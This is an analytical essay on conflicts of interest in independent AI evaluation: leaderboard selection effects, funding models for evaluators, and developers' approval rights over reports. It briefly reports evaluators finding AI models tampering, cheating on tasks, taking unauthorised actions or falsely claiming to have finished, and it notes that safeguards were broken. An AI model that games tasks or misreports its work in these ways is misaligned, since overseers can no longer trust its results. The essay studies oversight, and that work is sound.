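When Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, so the score announced in December was a poor guide to the product customers received. The gap between the two scores doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, and the two tests also differed in computing power, harness and choice of problems.

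Epoch AI now lists large donations in *Support Us*, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A developer may instead pay for work, as OpenAI did when it later commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch AI's 2026 test used unsolved Erdős problems, so there were no solutions to show a sponsor, which avoids one part of the conflict of interest.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

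On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. If two models' scores differ by d points, the higher-scoring model should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, ignoring ties. It should win about 64 per cent with a 100-point lead and about 52 per cent with a 17-point lead.

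*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that a few large companies had tested many private variants of their models under anonymous labels and did not have to publish the scores. Meta had 27 private variants on the main ranking in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The study found none from university laboratories.

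Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which develops competing models. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't change the count of private variants, which the operators did not dispute.

They also tried the practice themselves. They entered the same model twice without telling the operators, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

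The original abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* named Meta as the provider with 27 private variants. The abstract for the NeurIPS conference, where the researchers presented the paper later that year, refers instead to "one provider", although the data hadn't changed. As is usual with softened language, a reader can't tell whether someone objected or the researchers preferred the new wording.

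### Calculating the gain from the best of many tests

Each score depends partly on luck, because a different group of voters would have produced a slightly different number. If a developer enters N equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average exceed the true value by a known multiple of the standard error that depends on N. In the experiment with identical models, the 95 per cent ranges were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of between 10 and 11 points.

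| Variants tested | Multiple of the standard error | Average gain with a standard error of 10 points | Average gain with a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

A developer testing 27 equally good variants could expect to gain about 20 points from luck alone, slightly more than the 17 points that spanned four places in the experiment. The first ten variants provide about two thirds of the gain from 50, so even a strict limit on private testing would leave some of the advantage.

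Estimates of the real effect differ widely. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and found a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10. These figures can't both come from the same curve, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores varied. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table if the standard error is 5 points.

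Much of this dispute depends on whether the variants are equally good. For a developer to gain 50 points by testing 20 variants, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck alone produced in the experiment. Real differences in quality could account for the rest of the spread. LMArena argues that helping a developer find its best model is good, and that further votes soon remove the part of the score that came from luck.

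Real differences between variants and luck can both raise the best score. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is also 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the best of ten will be about 22 points above the average. Half of that gain is real and half is luck, so the published score should fall by about 11 points as new votes arrive.

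The real half reflects skill at winning votes, which may not be the skill a reader cares about. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in models' training examples from 0 to 70 per cent, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the models would gain in the Arena ranking itself.

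### The operators' reply and later changes

LMArena denied having a secret policy. It had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that the ranges around the two scores for the identical models overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference.

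That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. A developer that is allowed to publish the higher of two equally deserved scores benefits from this kind of chance variation. Willison made a similar complaint when the operators stressed that they publish only the released model's score. The developer can see the private scores before deciding which model to release.

The rules have since become stricter in some respects. In April 2026, LMArena, now called Arena, published a policy under which a privately tested model's score remains "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release. This should remove most of the luck. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The September 2025 policy did not include this condition. Arena also keeps a public list of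 retired models.

Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model. Singh and colleagues asked for a limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. Arena has adopted neither proposal, so readers still can't learn how many variants a published model beat.

The operators' own financial stake has grown in the meantime. Chatbot Arena began as a university project, but LMArena (2026) said in January that it made money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation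 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena now also ranks models by alignment, including how often they take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished a task. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking. Nothing public suggests that paying customers get better scores. But a company that depends on income from the developers it ranks has a reason to keep rules they like, probably including those that allow private testing.

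### Evidence from pollution audits and drug trials

FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena show how distortion can happen, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it does. Researchers in other fields have measured the effects of distortion.

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more for accurate readings.

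Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to replacing bad auditors with good ones. The trial doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together.

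The evidence on drug trials covers far more studies but can't establish cause as firmly. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

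Poor methods did not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. One would expect this if sponsors influenced the question, the comparison drug and the wording more than the measurements. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials of products that are likely to work, which would produce part of the difference without any bias.

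In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published articles with the records of the US drug regulator, which had received the results of all 74 registered trials. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, companies or researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen positive results in 94 per cent of the published trials, but the regulator judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive.

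### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat result supports a general concern about letting an organisation choose and pay its own examiner. The auditors had professional credentials and answered to a regulator, yet they still reported what their clients wanted. The drug evidence shows that technically sound studies can also produce a biased set of conclusions. Both lessons apply to AI developers that choose their evaluators and influence what becomes public.

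The sizes of the effects found in Gujarat don't carry over to AI evaluation. A second technician can check the concentration of a factory's smoke soon after the first, but an AI model's score depends on the version, the harness and the effort spent on elicitation. Two honest evaluators may therefore disagree, and a retest must reproduce all these conditions. False results are also likely to be less blatant in AI evaluation, because a developer can get a favourable report by narrowing the question, without asking anyone to invent a number.

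Central payment would also do little about an evaluator's wish for access to the next model. Random assignment would be difficult because only a few organisations can test a leading AI model, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors. But a second evaluator could still occasionally rerun a random tenth of the tasks on the same checkpoint, which would discourage careless work as well as bias.

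Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because the regulator held a complete record. Developers have no general duty to register an external evaluation before it starts, so nobody can count the missing AI evaluations in the same way.

### When evaluators publish unwelcome findings

Some evaluators will risk a developer's displeasure, and they have often published findings that embarrassed the developers they depend on for access. METR reported tampering by o3 and frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

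Examples of sponsored studies with unwelcome findings can't show that sponsored results are unbiased overall, because bias can make such findings rarer without eliminating them. Suppose half of all independently funded drug studies report that the product works. If sponsored studies do so 1.27 times as often, the ratio Cochrane found, about 64 per cent of them would report that the product works and 36 per cent would report disappointing results. Someone could collect hundreds of those disappointing results as examples of the sponsors' honesty without the bias being any smaller.

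A single critical report is weak evidence that an evaluator is unbiased. Suppose an unbiased evaluator would publish 80 per cent of its unwelcome findings, and a biased one 60 per cent. A reader who initially thinks the two equally likely, and then sees one unwelcome finding, should raise the probability that the evaluator is unbiased from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent (0.8/(0.8 + 0.6)).

Some unwelcome findings also harm the developer more than others. The flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards led to a repair that OpenAI could announce along with the problem. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would do the developer far more harm, so an evaluator's willingness to publish the first kind of finding is weak evidence of how it would handle the second.

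Favourable reports are just as inconclusive, since the model may really have behaved well. To tell honest reports from biased ones, readers would need to know about the evaluations that produced no report. A developer that wants credit for accepting criticism could publish a list of every external evaluation it has arranged, with the date, the question and the version tested, and add each result or the reason for withholding it.

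## Choosing who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that could lose its income over an unwelcome finding has a reason to avoid one. Funding became a pressing problem in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, because many qualified organisations were small nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

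The table compares five ways of paying for evaluations.

| Source of money | Who can stop it | Bias it invites | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer | Leniency, to win the next contract | Large |
| Free use of the model | The developer | Questions that suit the developer's terms | Small, since it covers only computing |
| Donations | A few large donors | Findings that match the donors' concerns | Moderate |
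| Government budget | Ministers and legislators | The government's own priorities | Large in principle, but low salaries make hiring hard |
| Common fund | Legislators, if a law sets the fees | Whatever the fund's administrator prefers | Large, but it needs a law |

### Fees from the developer

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, which can be direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. Some decline it because of their own policies. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but the company still decides whom to hire next time. If an evaluator charges $300,000 per evaluation and a developer releases six models a year, an unfavourable report on the first wouldn't lose the evaluator that fee, but it would put the next five, worth $1.5 million, at risk.

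Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give the top rating. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. These famous failures show how the incentive works but not how often it distorts results. The Gujarat pollution trial is better evidence on that question.

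The great advantage of charging developers is that they can afford far more testing than anyone pays for now. An evaluator with many paying clients also depends less on each of them, but evaluators who work inside developers may find it hard to have many clients. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reports that developers and evaluators have discussed a ban on working inside two developers at once, to protect trade secrets. If the ban applied to whole organisations, a paid evaluator would depend on one client. If it applied only to individuals, the evaluator could keep several clients but would need a separate team for each.

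### Accenture's work for Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would provide its first embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing the models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's investment may include its payments to Accenture. Accenture is investing partly in the hope that developers will buy evaluations, so it will want to keep them satisfied.

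Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic noted that there was no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation. In the long term, it wants governments or a common pool to provide the money, a position it had already taken in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Until then, it plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The agreement isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded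 evaluator” partnership*.

The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security product that the two launched together. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

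Accenture therefore sells services built on the model it is evaluating. Arthur Andersen stood to lose Enron's fees if it reported the fraud. Accenture could lose both Anthropic's fees and sales to its own clients, because a finding that Claude was unsafe would make its Claude services harder to sell. Its partnership with OpenAI gives it less reason to favour Claude over a rival, but more reason to reassure businesses about AI in general. These incentives don't show that Faculty's staff will be lenient.

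On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. It sets three minimum conditions:

- Developers should not own or govern the evaluator.
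- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- The evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

These conditions allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fee, so the letter's signatories would have more reason to object to Accenture's joint business group than to its fee. A dedicated practice with tens of thousands of trained staff is hard to call insignificant, though Accenture might reply that the group is a small part of its total business.

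Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) sets a different test, requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting company with many other clients could pass this test but fail the letter's second condition, while a small nonprofit that depended on Anthropic's fees could fail the test despite meeting all the letter's conditions. A sound rule would combine the two, because an evaluator can have a stake in a developer's success without needing the developer's money to survive.

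Accenture is paid for its work but has not so far had better access than METR, which funds its own. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave METR access much like an employee's in October, while Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage and had more limited access. Anthropic could check whether payment biases evaluations by asking Faculty and METR to answer the same question separately. If the paid evaluator's findings were repeatedly milder, that would be some evidence of bias, though differences in method could also explain it.

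### Free use of the model

METR accepts free model time from developers but no fees, and assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide reports. Free model time gives the evaluator no income, and it saves little on short tasks. In the worked budget for the hacking evaluation, computing was about 5 per cent of the total at $20 a run, but 46 per cent at $300 a run. An evaluator that gets free model time therefore becomes more dependent on it as tasks get longer.

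An evaluator that refused free access would still depend on the developer in other ways. It can pay the normal price to test a public model, but only the developer can provide an unreleased one. The developer can also end the evaluation by closing the account, no matter who pays.

Free use of a developer's models is more likely to influence which questions an evaluator chooses than what answers it reaches. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that academics rely on partnerships with companies for computing power and that this affects which questions they ask. For example, a researcher whose credits work only on one company's models will find it cheaper to study those models than to compare them with a rival's. A tight limit on usage also favours many short tests over a few long ones. The developer and the evaluator can reduce these effects by agreeing on the amount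 of free use before testing starts and ruling out cuts during the evaluation. The evaluator still needs money from another source to pay salaries.

### Donors and investors

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, which shows that philanthropy can support a substantial evaluator. But this is only about a fourteenth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation over five years, and METR's money also has to cover its research.

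A donor has an advantage over a developer because it usually has no product under test. But a few large donors can decide whether a nonprofit survives, and they may prefer findings that confirm their fears about AI. Donors can also have ties to developers. According to The Straits Times, some critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, argue that METR's links to people who invest in Anthropic or work there cast doubt on its independence. METR's statement doesn't fully address this criticism, since a ban on money from companies and executives may not cover investors or ordinary employees. To judge the criticism, a reader would need to know how much such donors gave and what they own.

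As a public benefit corporation, Apollo Research can raise money by selling shares, which lets it grow without waiting for donations. But its shareholders may expect a profit, and developers are obvious customers for an evaluator. The company's public purpose allows its directors to put safety before profit, though it doesn't remove the temptation to put profit first.

An evaluator's owners can also profit by selling the whole company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessments with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer is some evidence of independence. But owners who hope for a later offer have a reason to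 keep the developer happy, even if they charge it nothing.

### Government money

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, and taxes could pay for far more testing than donations can. But ministers and legislators can cut its budget or change its purpose. Hatheway describes how the Trump administration reorganised the US institute, CAISI, which focuses largely on national security. An institute with that focus may test models thoroughly for hacking ability but neglect harms that matter less to its ministry. Kalkar and colleagues mention salary caps, which make it hard for government institutes to compete with developers for staff.

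The UK AI Security Institute's public funding did not guarantee it access to models. The Trump administration barred American developers from giving the institute early access to their models for safety testing until 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

A government can also order an evaluation without paying for it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other regulated firm to undergo an outside review at the firm's expense. The authority can appoint the reviewer itself instead of letting the firm choose.

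### How a common fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluations through a compulsory fund and have no say in who carries them out. The fund would work in seven steps:

1. A law requires companies to pay a fee in advance and lets the authorities enforce unpaid bills.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified for which kinds of work. It does no evaluations itself.
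3. A separately governed administrator collects the fees on a sliding scale, based on how many models each company has, how much they change and how complex they are to assess. Neither developers nor evaluators help to govern it. A publicly accountable body approves its budget, and an outside auditor checks its accounts every year.
4. The administrator divides the money between evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and running costs. The reserve pays for repeat tests and investigations of incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
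5. Evaluators bid for the work by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first rejects bids that lack the necessary skills or security, then compares the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualify, it chooses by competition or takes them in turn.
6. The developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
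7. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it submits its report. It pays no more for a favourable result, and no more for finding extra faults.

The last step guards against alarmism as well as leniency. The protected reserve would also make it possible to check evaluators by repeating some of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

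Parts of this design exist elsewhere. American public companies must pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and drug manufacturers have paid fees since 1992 towards the US regulator's review of their products. But the accounting board doesn't assign auditors, and the drug regulator does its own reviews, so neither is a full precedent for a fund that chooses private evaluators.

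Developers could start a voluntary version without waiting for a law. Meta funds the Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that started with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take the money back, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. However, the board can't continue indefinitely unless Meta adds more money. A similar trust would protect an AI evaluator from losing its funding in the middle of an investigation, but the evaluator's staff would still know when the money was due to run out.

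### Cost, capture and the shortage of evaluators

The fund would cost about $54 million a year if it covered the six companies that signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI). This estimate assumes that each company releases a model every two months, about the average that Kalkar and colleagues cite for leading developers, and that the fund pays for evaluations of five subjects per release. That makes 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 evaluations a year, each assumed to cost $302,000, like the hacking evaluation in the worked budget. Developers might object to the expense, but it comes to $9 million per company, and Anthropic expects to invest more than 20 times that much in evaluation each year.

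The fund could save money by reusing tasks. If it paid the full price once for each subject and $102,000 for every repeat, the total would fall to about $19 million. But rotating evaluators would lose most of this saving if each new evaluator had to write its own tasks. To keep the saving, the fund would have to own the tasks and lend them out, which would increase the risk of a leak.

The cost objection is stronger against the broader plan Kalkar and colleagues prefer, which also covers businesses that use AI in risky ways, such as screening job applicants. A thousand such evaluations a year at $102,000 each would cost $102 million, and many of the companies paying would be much smaller than OpenAI. A legislature could start with the largest developers and add other companies once it knew the real costs.

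Capture is a more serious danger. The fund's administrator would deal constantly with a few rich developers that provide most of its income, know more than it does about the technology and could offer its staff better jobs. The developers couldn't refuse to pay, but they could lobby for a smaller budget or for narrow, predictable tests. If they captured the administrator, they could weaken every evaluation at once, whereas a developer that chooses its own evaluator can influence only the evaluations of its own models.

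Fixed terms, published rules and yearly audits would help, but an audit of the accounts won't show that the administrator keeps choosing undemanding plans. The administrator should also publish the losing bids after each evaluation, with any secrets removed, so that outsiders can see what it turned down. Kalkar and her co-authors propose keeping evaluators out of the fund's management. They work for organisations that could bid for its money, which is another reason to do so.

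The shortage of evaluators is the hardest problem, because money can't solve it quickly. In the worked budget, building the tasks, running the tests and reading the transcripts took 1,760 hours, roughly one person's working year. The 180 evaluations would need about 180 skilled people, or about 60 if the fund reused its tasks. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into private companies, which pay more than universities can.

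With so few evaluators, a developer could effectively choose its own by using its right to object to the others. Suppose only two organisations are qualified to test a model's hacking ability, and the developer prefers the more lenient one. It could offer the stricter one a consulting contract or hire one of its senior staff, then object that the organisation has a conflict of interest. The administrator would need the power to ignore conflicts that a developer had created.

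Some of the best evaluators might also refuse the fund's money. METR would have to decide whether compulsory fees paid through an independent administrator count as funding from AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues propose grants for new evaluators and would let specialists bid together, but training people to test leading models will take years. Meanwhile, the fund could begin with a few important evaluations a year and use part of its reserve to pay a second team to repeat some of the work.

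### What an evaluator should disclose

Until a common fund exists, readers will have to judge each arrangement separately, so every published evaluation should include a statement covering five subjects:

- **Payments.** The evaluator should state who paid for the work, how much, and whether the developer has promised or discussed further contracts. It should also give the developer's share of its income over the past year. A large company should give this figure for the unit that did the work as well, because a fee that is trivial for the company may pay most of the unit's salaries. Nonprofits should name their large donors and any known stakes those donors have in developers.
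- **Free model use.** The statement should value this at the public price, or at an estimated price for an unreleased model, and list any limits on use.
- **Shareholdings.** These include shares and options held by the evaluator, its staff and their immediate families, as well as any talks about a sale to the developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company often can't sell their shares for some time. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that anyone with a direct holding, or a close relative who has one, should take no part in evaluating that company.
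- **Other contracts.** The evaluator should list joint products, consulting, resale agreements and training deals with the developer and its competitors. US law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit since 2002. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop AI evaluators from selling advice to the developers they assess, including help with fixing the faults they find.
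- **Movement of staff.** The statement should say which members of the team used to work for the developer and when they left, and whether anyone is discussing a job there.

An evaluator may need the developer's permission to disclose its fee or other terms of their agreement. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 treat the agreement's terms as confidential, and those terms would normally include the fee. In September 2026, OpenAI said assessors should disclose their conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express. An evaluator should therefore ask for a written exception covering these disclosures before it signs, when it can still refuse the work.

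The statement also needs updating after publication. If the lead evaluator joins the developer three months after a favourable report, readers should be able to learn this from the report's page.

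## Agreeing what may be published

An evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish its findings as well as to disclose its fee. A confidentiality clause defines what the evaluator must keep secret, and an ownership clause determines who holds the rights to the results. If the contract requires prior approval, the developer reads the report first and can block its publication. Under a narrower contract, the developer can only redact particular information before publication. The evaluator may or may not be allowed to tell readers that something is missing.

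### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published contract excerpts that it calls illustrative. The excerpts use "Supplier" for the evaluator in some places and "Researcher" in another, so they probably come from more than one contract. A given evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms.

Under the publication clause, the evaluator either keeps the right to use its results for research and education or, where OpenAI owns them, gets that right back under a licence. The use must be noncommercial, so a for-profit evaluator should ask whether a free report that attracts new clients counts as commercial. The use also must not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and the evaluator must submit its work for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure.

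The confidentiality clause covers the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own work product, and what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products and research. The evaluator may use this material only to work for OpenAI. Read literally, the clause would stop an evaluator from testing another developer's model with a task it wrote for OpenAI. In the worked budget, losing the right to reuse tasks and human results would add $200,000 to the cost of the next evaluation. An evaluator should list the tasks and tools it already owns and negotiate the right to reuse any new ones.

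Confidential information also includes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. A model version is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date. This restriction therefore stops covering results from the released version at launch, but it still covers results from a helpful-only version or an early checkpoint, which may be the best evidence of what the model can do. If OpenAI used a model internally and never released it, every finding about that model would remain confidential.

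A separate clause lists exceptions to confidentiality. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. It doesn't apply to noncommercial research results from a publicly available version. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, after trying to limit the disclosure. The excerpts contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator or another developer.

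| Material | Before the model's release | After the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the released version | Written approval needed | Free under the exceptions clause, but the publication clause still requires approval |
| Results from a helpful-only version or early checkpoint | Written approval needed | Written approval still needed |
| OpenAI's private answers to questions | Written approval needed | Written approval still needed |

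Where a contract includes the two-year limit, some of this material can eventually be published. By then, a developer that releases a model every two months will have released twelve more.

The stated purposes of OpenAI's review are to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit the review to these. They also specify no grounds for refusal, set no deadline and provide no appeal. On these terms, OpenAI could refuse a report because it was embarrassing, make approval depend on milder wording, or reply only after the launch.

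In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not interfere with conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. An informal understanding may work well for years, but an evaluator can't enforce it if the developer's managers change their minds.

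### The arguments over prior approval

METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. A developer can tell an evaluator much more if it knows that its competitors won't read the details. Evaluators also learn things that could help criminals. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with access to a developer's safety classifiers may discover how to get past them. The developer may be the only one who knows that a flaw the evaluator found is still unfixed in another of its products.

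The developer can also correct mistakes that an outsider couldn't find. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint it was testing, and that METR should ideally repeat its runs. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records criticisms that METR withdrew or softened after Anthropic answered its questions privately.

These are good reasons to let a developer read a draft, but they don't justify a veto over the whole report. A comment period is enough to correct errors, and a power to remove specified material protects secrets and dangerous details. A veto also lets the developer suppress accurate conclusions that are safe to publish. Charnock and colleagues count reputational damage from concerning model behaviour among the risks of wider access. Developers will worry about that damage, but it is a poor reason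 for secrecy because the public needs to know about such behaviour.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers some evidence against the objection that a developer will share less if it can't stop a report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them had the right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. A developer could still object that no list can anticipate every secret.

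The companies had other protections, however. Each could redact its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until it approved the use of its information, each company could also leave the project without any public announcement. A company that disliked its private findings could therefore have kept them out of the report by leaving. The project shows that developers will share a great deal without a veto over the final text when they can withdraw, but it doesn't show whether they would do so if they couldn't.

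### How an unused veto changes a report

An evaluator may soften its report before submitting it if it knows the developer can veto publication. Suppose a blunt report has a 70 per cent chance of approval and a milder one has a 95 per cent chance. The evaluator values publishing the blunt report at 10 points, publishing the milder one at 8, and a refusal at 0. Submitting the blunt report is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, and submitting the milder one is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. The evaluator therefore submits the milder report and the developer approves it unchanged, so the veto has affected what is published even though the developer never used it.

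In this example, the evaluator will soften the report if it values the milder version at more than about 74 per cent of the blunt one (0.7/0.95). METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports that OpenAI reviewed first, but the public can't see which sentences, if any, they left out because OpenAI might object. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but any softening would have happened earlier, during drafting.

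Evaluators still face some pressure when companies have no veto. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions about the four-company report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Cutting such claims is normal editing, but METR's admission suggests that it might have edited differently if it hadn't needed the companies' cooperation again.

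Evaluators can't easily make up for a cautious report by speaking more freely elsewhere. Under its confidentiality policy, METR tells staff to base comments about AI developers only on public information. This protects developers' secrets, but it also prevents an evaluator whose report has been blocked from hinting at the findings in an interview.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Before developers began admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic wrote a report on the risks of its own models, gave METR the full text, and asked it to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions. Anthropic released METR's first review together with its own report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes this as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy.

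METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria:

1. Scope: how much Anthropic removed, and what kind of information it was.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency.
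4. Materiality: whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

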